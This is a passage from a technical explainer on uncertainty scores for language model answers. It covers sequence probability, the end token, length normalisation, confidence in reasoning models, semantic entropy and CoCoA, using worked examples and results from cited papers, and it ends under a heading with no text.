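A low probability for the most likely answer also does not show why the model is uncertain. If a user asks "Who won the race?", the model may be able to name the winner of any race, but the question does not specify which one. Vashurin and colleagues therefore split the Bayes risk further and measure how much of it would disappear if the user clarified the question. They tested this on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, with a small Gemma model and entropy over meanings. The part due to unclear wording identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.66, while total uncertainty was barely better than guessing, at 0.52. These tests did not include G-NLL, but it also combines both causes in a single number.

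### Include the end token

The product must include the probability of the end token, as in the Canberra example. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) point out in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* that it is not always clear whether published work includes this probability.

In one example, a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica is. It generates "vatican" as the first token with probability 0.8. It then either ends the answer, with probability 0.6, or continues with "city", with probability 0.4.

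| Answer | Without the end token | With the end token |
|---|---|---|
| vatican | 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| vatican city | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.32 |
| All other answers | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Leaving out the end token counts "vatican city" twice, so the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1.12, leaving an impossible −0.12 for all other answers. It also lowers the NLL of "vatican" from 0.73 to 0.22, which makes the short answer look much more certain than it is.

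Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also used the total probability of the answers missing from a sample as an uncertainty score. With a sample of one answer, this is one minus the answer's probability, the same formula as MSP. They tested the score on 500 trivia questions with the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. With the end token included, it did about as well as predictive entropy. A version without the end token did worst when they sampled several answers, but it also adjusted for length, so the test does not isolate the effect of the end token.

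### Use the model's raw probabilities

Sequence probability uses the model's distribution before any temperature adjustment or settings that remove improbable tokens are applied. In their theorem, Aichberger and colleagues treat such settings only as ways of drawing answers and compute each answer's NLL from the model's own distribution.

Changing the decoding settings can make the score meaningless. Top-k sampling with k = 1 always picks the same tokens as greedy decoding. But if the program rescales the probabilities after removing all other tokens, each chosen token has a probability of 1, and every answer has an NLL of 0. With k = 2, the same rescaling lowers the NLL of the greedy answer in the Canberra example from 1.20 to 1.10.

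Using the same temperature for all questions doesn't solve the problem, because the effect depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top answers to two questions are each a single token. The first has a probability of 0.5 and one rival with 0.5, while the second has 0.45 and 55 rivals with 0.01 each. The first answer is more certain by raw probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the first stays at 0.5 while the second rises to 0.97, which reverses the ranking.

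Users of commercial services can check this by requesting the log-probability of the same first token at two temperatures. It should not change, apart from small rounding differences. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek provide log-probabilities only for the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so an entropy calculated from them is probably slightly too low. G-NLL does not have this problem, because greedy decoding always chooses the token at the top of the list.

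## What happens to sequence probability as answers get longer?

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. At a probability of 0.95 per token, an answer of 5 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.77, one of 50 tokens has 0.08, and one of 500 has about 7 in a trillion. The NLLs are 0.26, 2.6 and 26.

A long answer can therefore rank as less certain than a short one even when the model gives each of its tokens a higher probability. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69. An answer of fourteen tokens at 0.95 each has an NLL of 0.72, so ranking by NLL makes it the less certain of the two. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether longer answers are wrong more often, which varies by task.

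### Dividing by length

Length normalisation divides the NLL by the number of tokens, n:

NLL(y) / n = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The exponential of the average negative log-probability per token is the perplexity, and one divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05 at any length. *LUMOS* (2026), a method for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, uses the geometric mean to measure how strongly the model favours an answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution and credits Malinin and Gales with popularising it in 2020.

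In the Canberra example, normalising reverses the order of the two leading answers.

| Complete answer | Tokens, with the end token | Sequence probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| The answer is Sydney | 3 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Canberra | 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Canberra, Australia | 3 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

"The capital is Canberra" moves ahead because its end token has probability 1, which adds nothing to the NLL but counts as a third token. Its first two tokens alone have a geometric mean probability of only 0.55. Predictable tokens, such as a stock phrase at the end, can lower any answer's perplexity but never its NLL.

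The values in the last column add up to about 2.5, so they are not probabilities of the five answers. The argument from the zero-one score for using the mode's probability doesn't apply to them.

### Why normalising overcorrects

Perplexity is also biased by length, but in the opposite direction. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty scores on translation into English, one-sentence summaries of news articles and school mathematics. They took 2,000 random examples from each dataset and fitted straight lines to show how each uncertainty score and the quality of the answers changed with answer length.

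The table shows the slopes for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with scores and lengths rescaled. Mean token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all steps.

| Task | NLL | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| News summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | 0.062 |
| School mathematics | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

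The NLL rises with length in every task, while perplexity and mean token entropy fall. For summaries, normalising by length replaces the upward trend with a stronger downward one. The mathematics results are more worrying for anyone who relies on perplexity, because longer solutions are wrong more often but have lower perplexity, which would normally be read as less uncertainty.

Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that average log-probability rises with a token's position and its distance from the last punctuation mark. A long answer has a larger share of these easy tokens, which helps lower its perplexity. To compare candidate texts during generation, Shi and colleagues multiply each token's probability by a factor that shrinks as position and distance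 from punctuation increase. They also cap the result so that tokens the model predicts with very high confidence can't dominate the comparison.

### Taking the length trend out

Vashurin and colleagues propose subtracting the part of a score that length predicts. They fit a line to the scores u of a set of example answers,

û(y) = α × length + β

and use the remainder, u(y) − û(y), as the corrected score. This needs no labels of right and wrong answers.

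Suppose the line predicts an NLL of 3 for answers of 10 tokens and 11 for answers of 50 tokens. A 10-token answer with an NLL of 6 then has a corrected score of 3, and a 50-token answer with an NLL of 9 has a corrected score of −2. The long answer looks more doubtful by raw NLL, but the short one looks more doubtful by the corrected score because it is unusually improbable for its length.

Removing the whole trend would be wrong in mathematics, where longer answers really are worse. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, q̂(y), to the quality of labelled examples and subtract that as well:

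corrected score = u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y)

If quality falls with length, this raises the uncertainty of long answers again, but only as much as the fall in quality justifies. The scores and the quality need to be on similar scales. For example, if predicted accuracy falls from 0.9 for the short answer to 0.5 for the long one, the corrected scores become 2.1 and −2.5, so the gap between them shrinks only from 5 to 4.6.

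The next table gives the average gain in PRR over the uncorrected score. Vashurin and colleagues used the first formula for translation and the second for the other two tasks. The ranges for translation cover three automatic quality measures.

| Score | Translation | News summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
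| Mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The correction improves the NLL most in translation, where length has little to do with quality. It doesn't improve the NLL in mathematics, where longer answers tend to be worse and the NLL's bias against them already helps. Perplexity improves most in mathematics because the correction restores information that dividing by length had removed. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, perplexity's PRR in mathematics rose from 0.25 to 0.36, while the NLL's stayed at 0.30.

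Fitting a cubic curve instead of a line made little consistent difference. The correction needs example answers from the same task because the slopes differ so much between tasks. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases.

### When does normalising help?

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise sequence probability for length. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, consider the joint probability unsuitable for comparing answers of different lengths because it changes exponentially with length, so they average the token probabilities instead. *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalising makes the NLL much worse at detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Its AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B are as follows:

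| Dataset | Total NLL | NLL per token | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.657 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.763 |
| DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 0.826 | 0.538 | 0.787 |

On the two harder datasets, counting tokens works almost as well as the total NLL, and the NLL per token is only slightly better than guessing. The total NLL is probably measuring mostly length there. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the total NLL also worked better than the NLL per token on all three datasets.

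Both sides can be right, because they make different assumptions about length and difficulty. In translation, the source sentence largely determines the length of the output, and a long sentence is not necessarily hard. In mathematics, harder problems need longer solutions, so length is evidence of difficulty.

Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens and half have 100, all with a probability of 0.97 per token. If 90% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones are right, the NLL has an AUROC of 0.70. The NLL per token is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is 0.50. If 75% of both groups are right, length doesn't predict correctness, and both scores have an AUROC of 0.50. In real data, the second case is worse for the NLL because differences in length hide real differences in confidence.

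The translation results contain a small test of this idea. Vashurin and colleagues compared the scores on eight datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, measuring quality with a model called Comet. The NLL had a higher PRR than perplexity on four datasets, the same on one, and a lower one on the three where quality fell least with length. The largest gap was for Finnish, where perplexity had a PRR of 0.52 and the NLL 0.19. With a different quality measure, MetricX, perplexity did better on all eight datasets, so which score does better can depend on how quality is measured.

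Whether a product or an average of token probabilities is the better measure also depends on how much harm a single mistake does. In a proof or calculation, one wrong step can spoil the result, so a longer solution has more chances to fail. If each token's probability were its chance of being right, given that all earlier tokens were right, the product would be the chance that the whole solution is right. A translation with one bad word in 50 is still mostly good, so an average describes it better than a product.

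Length normalisation has little to correct when answers have similar lengths. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested normalisation in a measure that combines sequence probability with the spread of meanings among sampled answers. Normalising made only small and inconsistent differences on short answers about pictures. On long answers, the normalised version did better than all the other methods tested.

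Relying on length is also risky when the questions change. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on five benchmarks. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Moving from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks lowered its AUROC for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. If total NLL works well on one set of questions because long answers there are often wrong, it may fail in the same way on other questions.

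### Giving more weight to important tokens

Dividing by length gives every token the same weight, which causes different problems in short and long answers. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that one unusual word with a low probability can give an otherwise confident answer a poor score. In long answers, an important token may barely affect the score. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.92 to the average NLL of a 5-token answer but only 0.009 to that of a 500-token answer.

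TokenSAR, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

TokenSAR(y) = −Σₜ [Rₜ / Σₛ Rₛ] × log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here Rₜ is the relevance of token t, which depends on how much removing the token changes the meaning. Suppose a model answers "It was Darwin", and the relevances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the three NLLs are 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, most of the uncertainty is in the first token. If they are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, most of it is in the name. The plain average is 0.43 in both cases, while TokenSAR gives 0.20 in the first and 0.90 in the second.

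MARS (meaning-aware response scoring) also gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. Both methods need a separate model to judge the tokens, so they are less simple than sequence probability. Both are also still averages, so if longer answers are wrong more often, they can miss this just as perplexity does.

### Using only a few tokens

Another approach is to ignore most tokens. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), about 20% of the positions in a response strongly influence the reasoning that follows. At the other positions, the most likely token often has a probability above 0.9, so averaging over all positions dilutes the signal. When the method uses a model's confidence as a training reward, it normalises over only the most uncertain 20% of positions.

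*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages the probabilities of the least probable 10% of tokens. Suppose a response has 900 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and 100 with a probability of 0.3. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 0.92. If the 100 uncertain tokens had a probability of 0.6 instead, the overall average would rise only to 0.95, but the average of the lowest 10% would double from 0.3 to 0.6, which shows the difference much more clearly.

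A program can also stop generating before the answer is complete. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) compute a score for each token from its positive logits and average the M highest scores. Generation stops once no new token has entered the top M for a set number of steps. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two sets of questions about given texts.

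| Dataset | AUROC, full answer | AUROC, stopped early | Average tokens, full answer | Average tokens, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.793 | 0.791 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| NewsQA | 0.751 | 0.750 | 15.7 | 11.7 |

Stopping early barely reduced accuracy in detecting errors, but it saved only three or four tokens per answer. Zhu and colleagues did not test long-form answers, where the savings could be much larger. The best number of tokens to average also varied. On NewsQA, 1 to 5 worked well, while questions about medical records needed about 20 to 50.

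Adding the same constant to all logits changes this score but leaves every token probability, and so the sequence probability, unchanged. The score can therefore use information that softmax discards, but users cannot compute it from a service that provides only log-probabilities.

### Models that reason before they answer

For a reasoning model, the probability of the reasoning r and the answer a together is

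p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

The reasoning dominates this product because it contains far more tokens. At a probability of 0.95 per token, 5,000 tokens of reasoning have an NLL of 256. A final answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each adds only 1.4. The total NLL therefore barely reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

An alternative is to score only the answer, using p(a | x, r). *LUMOS* computes its answer probabilities for reasoning tasks from the question, one generated line of reasoning and the answer. This probability depends on the particular reasoning the model happened to generate.

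Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the answer 12 in 60% of runs and to 15 in the other 40%. In both cases, the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it reached and 0.01 to the other. Because the 0.99 is conditional on the reasoning, it doesn't reflect the chance that another run would reach a different answer.

The probability of an answer across all lines of reasoning is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

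In the example, the answer 12 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A real model has far too many possible lines of reasoning to compute this sum exactly. Sampling can estimate it, because the share of runs that end in 12 approaches p(12 | x) as the number of runs grows. Majority voting uses the same count. But sampling many runs loses the main advantage of sequence probability, which is that it needs only one answer.

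Althoubi found that a high answer probability after reasoning can count as evidence against the answer. Althoubi tested the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and combined six signals, including the answer's log-probability, the length and the agreement among samples, into one predictor of correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with thinking off and −0.379 with thinking on.

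A negative weight in a combined predictor shows what the log-probability adds once the other five signals are known. The log-probability would not necessarily have a negative weight if used alone. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning determines the model's answer before the answer begins. The answer's probability would then reflect how strongly the reasoning favors that answer, which can be just as strong when the reasoning is wrong.

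### Scoring the reasoning

Since neither probability is satisfactory, several methods look for signs of doubt within the reasoning. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), or DeepConf, starts from the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step, p₁ to pₖ. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) gives its token confidence as

c = −(1/k) × [log p₁ + … + log pₖ]

Higher values of c mean more confidence, even though the formula looks like an average NLL. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, c is 3.08, because the two unlikely candidates have very negative logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, c is only 1.11.

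DeepConf averages c over overlapping groups of tokens, so that the average for the whole response doesn't hide a short stretch of low confidence. It can score a response by its least confident group, the least confident 10% of groups, or the final part of the reasoning. Suppose c is 3 for all of a 10,000-token response except 500 consecutive tokens, where it is 1. The overall average falls only to 2.9, but the lowest average for a group of 2,048 tokens is about 2.5.

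The group size has to suit the length of the reasoning. If a response is shorter than one group, the least confident group is the whole response. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) therefore uses groups of 64 tokens instead of the original 2,048 for problems that need less reasoning.

Unlike the NLL, DeepConf needs normalising by length. On MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B, *TokUR* reports an AUROC of 0.718 for DeepConf with normalising and 0.258 without it. The unnormalised score adds up confidence, whereas the NLL adds up doubt, so longer solutions score as more confident even though they are wrong more often. Self-Certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.238 without normalising. Reversing that ranking would give 0.762, close to the 0.763 that length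 alone achieved, so the unnormalised score was measuring little besides length.

### How much of the signal is length?

Researchers can separate confidence from length by comparing only answers of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space* with three reasoning models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral's Magistral Small. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level subjects. They sorted the answers into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

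| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| NLL per token | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Over all answers, length alone did better than NLL per token and DeepConf. Among answers of similar length, length was little better than guessing, while the other two did about as well as before. TokUR, which repeats the computation with slightly altered model weights, fell from second place to second-last, ahead of only length. Semantic entropy required ten sampled answers per question but did no better than DeepConf, which needs one.

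U-Lens, which Braun and colleagues propose, did best. It starts from words that express doubt or certainty and finds the matching directions in the model's internal state. It then measures how strongly the state at the end of the reasoning points towards doubt and multiplies the result by the mean token entropy of the reasoning. U-Lens needs no labelled answers or repeated sampling, but it does need access to the model's internal state, which most commercial services don't provide.

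This comparison doesn't include the total NLL. The paper's MSP score is the maximum softmax probability, which is based on the top token probabilities, not the probability of the whole sequence. Given how well length did over all answers, the total NLL might do well too, but it would probably lose much of its advantage among answers of similar length.

### Does the pattern of uncertainty help?

A single average also discards the order in which uncertainty rises and falls. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, 2026) keep some of this information. They measure uncertainty at every token in several ways and describe each series by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns predict right answers.

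The tests used greedy decoding on five small models, with half a billion to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807, compared with 0.491 to 0.728 for Self-Certainty. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in responses that led to right answers than in those that led to wrong ones. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the AUROC varied much more, from 0.519 to 0.799.

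The early part of a response was often enough. The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801, so a program could stop a doubtful solution early and start again. However, GSM8K solutions are short, and Grünefeld and colleagues initially limited the reasoning to 2,048 tokens. In a solution of 30,000 tokens, the first 300 may do little more than restate the problem.

### Do these scores improve the final answer?

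DeepConf can weight each answer's vote by its confidence, much like the probability-weighted voting that Zenn and Geiping tested. Althoubi tested seven methods that weight votes by signals such as log-probability, entropy and length, using eight samples per question. No method was significantly better than plain majority voting in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, after correction for the number of tests.

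Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. DeepConf can also discard the least confident responses before the vote, but Althoubi did not test such filtering.

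## Does sequence probability measure doubt about the answer or about its wording?

Sequence probability measures doubt about both the answer and its wording, because it is the probability of one exact text. It falls when a model spreads its probability over different answers or over different wordings of the same answer. In the Canberra example, greedy decoding returns "The capital is Canberra", which has a probability of 0.30. "Canberra" has 0.36 and "Canberra, Australia" has 0.04, so the model names Canberra with a probability of 0.70. The two Sydney answers account for the remaining 0.30.

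### The probability of a meaning

The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts s that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x)

No term in this sum is negative, so no wording can be more probable than its meaning. Sequence probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the meaning. The NLL of an answer y splits into two parts:

NLL(y) = −log p(c | x) − log [p(y | x) / p(c | x)]

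The first part depends on how probable the meaning is, and the second on how much of that probability goes to this wording. Of the greedy answer's NLL of 1.20, 0.36 reflects doubt about the city and the other 0.84 comes from the choice of words.

We can therefore learn more from a high sequence probability than from a low one. If one wording has a probability of 0.9, all rival answers together have at most 0.1, so that answer is the model's most probable one, whether or not it is correct. A wording with a probability of 0.05 could be one of 20 ways to give the model's only answer, or one of 20 different answers.

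Wording can change the ranking of questions by NLL because it takes a larger share of the probability in some questions than in others. Suppose the answer to another question is a year, and the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.40, 1913 a probability of 0.35 and 1911 a probability of 0.25. The NLL of "1912" is 0.92, so it looks safer than "The capital is Canberra" at 1.20. But the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 when all wordings of that answer are counted, compared with only 0.40 for 1912.

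The same problem occurs in real models. Fadeeva and colleagues list the ten most probable answers that beam search found for each of several questions with Google's Gemma 3 4B. The last column below gives the total probability of the listed wordings that mean the same as the greedy answer.

| Question | Greedy answer | Its probability | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Beethoven symphony is the "Pastoral"? | 6 | 0.169 | 0.610 |
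| What currency does Cyprus use? | Cyprus pound | 0.091 | 0.107 |

Both greedy answers have a low probability, but for different reasons. "6" is correct, but the probability is split between it and "sixth", "6th" and "six", which mean the same thing. "Cyprus pound" is out of date, since Cyprus adopted the euro in 2008, and five spellings of "euro" have a combined probability of 0.668. The probability was split over ways of writing a number even though the prompts included five examples of short answers, which leaves less room for different phrasings.

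Even one visible text can have several probabilities, because different token sequences can produce it. A model might produce "Canberra" as a single token or as "Can" followed by "berra", and each version has its own probability. In the list for a question about the actor in *The Santa Clause*, "Tim Allen" appears twice, with probabilities of 0.318 and 0.007. Beam search keeps only distinct token sequences, so the two must differ in their tokens, perhaps because of an invisible space. Counting only the first version leaves out very little of the answer's probability here.

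### Surface form competition

Researchers met this problem earlier in multiple-choice tests, where a program compared the probabilities of the listed options and picked the highest. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) ask what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but "Bathtub", which is not on the list, takes much of the probability, so an unsuitable option such as "Puddle" can score higher. In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the right option is written as "U.S. of A."

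Their remedy divides each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | neutral text)

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 with the question and 0.00001 without it, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 100 and 10, so the rare but fitting phrase scores higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring answers this way raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues.

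Competition between wordings does not always change which option is chosen. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the choice cannot change if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, unlisted texts have at most 0.15, less than the gap of 0.35. The first option would still win even if all of that 0.15 belonged to synonyms of the second.

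This condition makes the choice of answer reliable, but not the uncertainty score. The winning option would have the same NLL if the probability of its meaning were anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of texts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
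2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

The formula is the same as for predictive entropy, with meanings in place of texts:

SE = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In the Canberra example, the semantic entropy is 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 1.20, or about 0.61 nats. The predictive entropy is 1.41 nats, so the remaining 0.80, more than half, comes from wording. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which predictive entropy is the same whether two answers differ in meaning or only in wording. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the predictive entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the predictive entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

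The second step needs a test for whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use mutual entailment, which requires each answer to follow logically from the other. "She died of breast cancer" entails "She died of cancer", but the reverse does not hold, so these go into different groups. The test also has to include the question, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers a question about France's capital.

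A separate language model, DeBERTa-large, judges whether each answer entails the other. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge because it agreed well with human raters.

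Even careful grouping by meaning can divide answers too finely. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The method put the year and the full date into different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the day matters depends on what the user wants to know, and a general entailment test can't determine that.

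### Estimating it from a few samples

In the third step, the product for each answer must include the end token's probability, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues recommend. Without it, the sum for Canberra would be 0.74 instead of 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised values, which are not probabilities, so they rescale the group totals to sum to one. This gives Canberra a total of 0.64 and a semantic entropy of 0.65.

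The published formulas also weight the groups differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. Kuhn and colleagues estimate semantic entropy with a plain average of −log p(c | x) over the groups found. For Canberra and Sydney, this gives (0.36 + 1.20) / 2 = 0.78, even if the sample contains every possible answer. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which gives the correct 0.61.

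A discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. The estimate is 0.67 if six of ten samples name Canberra, 0.61 if seven do, and 0.50 if eight do. This version works with services that return only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

Grouping is harder for long texts, because two paragraphs rarely agree on everything. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into single factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They scored each claim by calculating the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaging over the questions. This method can locate a doubtful claim within a paragraph, but it requires several new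 answers for every claim.

Semantic entropy detects answers whose meaning varies between samples, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model has learned a mistake and repeats it in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero.

### Maximum cluster probability

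Semantic entropy comes from the logarithmic score. Aichberger and colleagues derive its counterpart by applying the zero-one score to groups of answers with the same meaning, which gives

1 − max p(c | x)

where the maximum runs over all meanings. They call this measure maximum cluster probability, or MCP. In the Canberra example, it is 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the most probable single text.

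MCP fits the usual tests better than sequence probability does, because graders mostly accept any wording of the right answer. But sequence probability needs only one answer, whereas MCP needs more because the network never outputs the probability of a meaning. A program has to find other wordings and add up their probabilities, which takes about as much computation as semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether an approximation could use less computation and how closely the probability of the best text tracks that of the best meaning.

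The simplest estimate is the share of samples in the largest group. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) uses it as a baseline and returns an answer from that group. With ten samples and a true probability of 0.70, the share is typically off by about 0.14.

Both MCP and semantic entropy describe the question as a whole, so they can mislead if the program returns an answer from a smaller group. For the question about Cyprus, answers meaning the euro form the largest group, with a probability of at least 0.668. MCP therefore suggests at most a one-in-three chance of error. But the greedy answer, "Cyprus pound", belongs to a group with a probability of only about 0.11.

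### Comparing the returned answer with alternatives

Dissimilarity avoids this mismatch by measuring how much the model's other answers differ from the returned answer y\*:

D(y\*) = Σ p(y | x) [1 − s(y, y\*)]

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all answers y. The dissimilarity is one minus the expected utility in minimum Bayes risk decoding, with similarity as the utility. If s is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the dissimilarity is the probability that the model would give an answer with a different meaning from y\*. It is 0.30 for any wording of Canberra and 0.70 for any wording of Sydney. In practice, a program samples about ten answers, and a separate model rates how similar each one is to y\*.

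This approach assumes that answers that agree with the model's other answers are more often right. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) states the assumption in three mathematical forms and finds support for it on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine dissimilarity with sequence probability by multiplying the two:

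CoCoA(y\*) = NLL(y\*) × D(y\*)

The table shows the result for each answer the program might return in the Canberra example.

| Returned answer | NLL | Dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The answer is Sydney | 1.61 | 0.70 | 1.13 |
| Canberra | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Canberra, Australia | 3.22 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Sydney | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.61 |

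"Canberra, Australia" is the most doubtful answer by NLL alone. With CoCoA, both Sydney answers are more doubtful than all three wordings of Canberra. Wording still has a large effect on the CoCoA scores, which range from 0.31 to 0.97 for Canberra.

With perfect similarity ratings and unlimited samples, dissimilarity alone would give the probability of a different meaning, and multiplying by the NLL would only reintroduce the effect of wording. The NLL could still help in practice because ten samples give a rough estimate, while the NLL of the returned answer is exact. But when all the samples agree, the dissimilarity is close to zero, and so is the product, whatever the NLL is. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, all ten samples match it about 11% of the time, and the product is then close to zero, as it is for an answer with a probability of 0.99.

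Vashurin and colleagues describe multiplication as a heuristic, though it worked better than addition in their tests. They also object that the sums in methods such as semantic entropy are unstable because they add the probabilities of different wordings, which can vary widely. This instability comes from the small sample, because the sum over all wordings with the same meaning is exactly the probability of that meaning. If a sample includes "Canberra, Australia" but not the other two wordings, the sum for Canberra is 0.04 instead of 0.70.

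### Beam search instead of random samples

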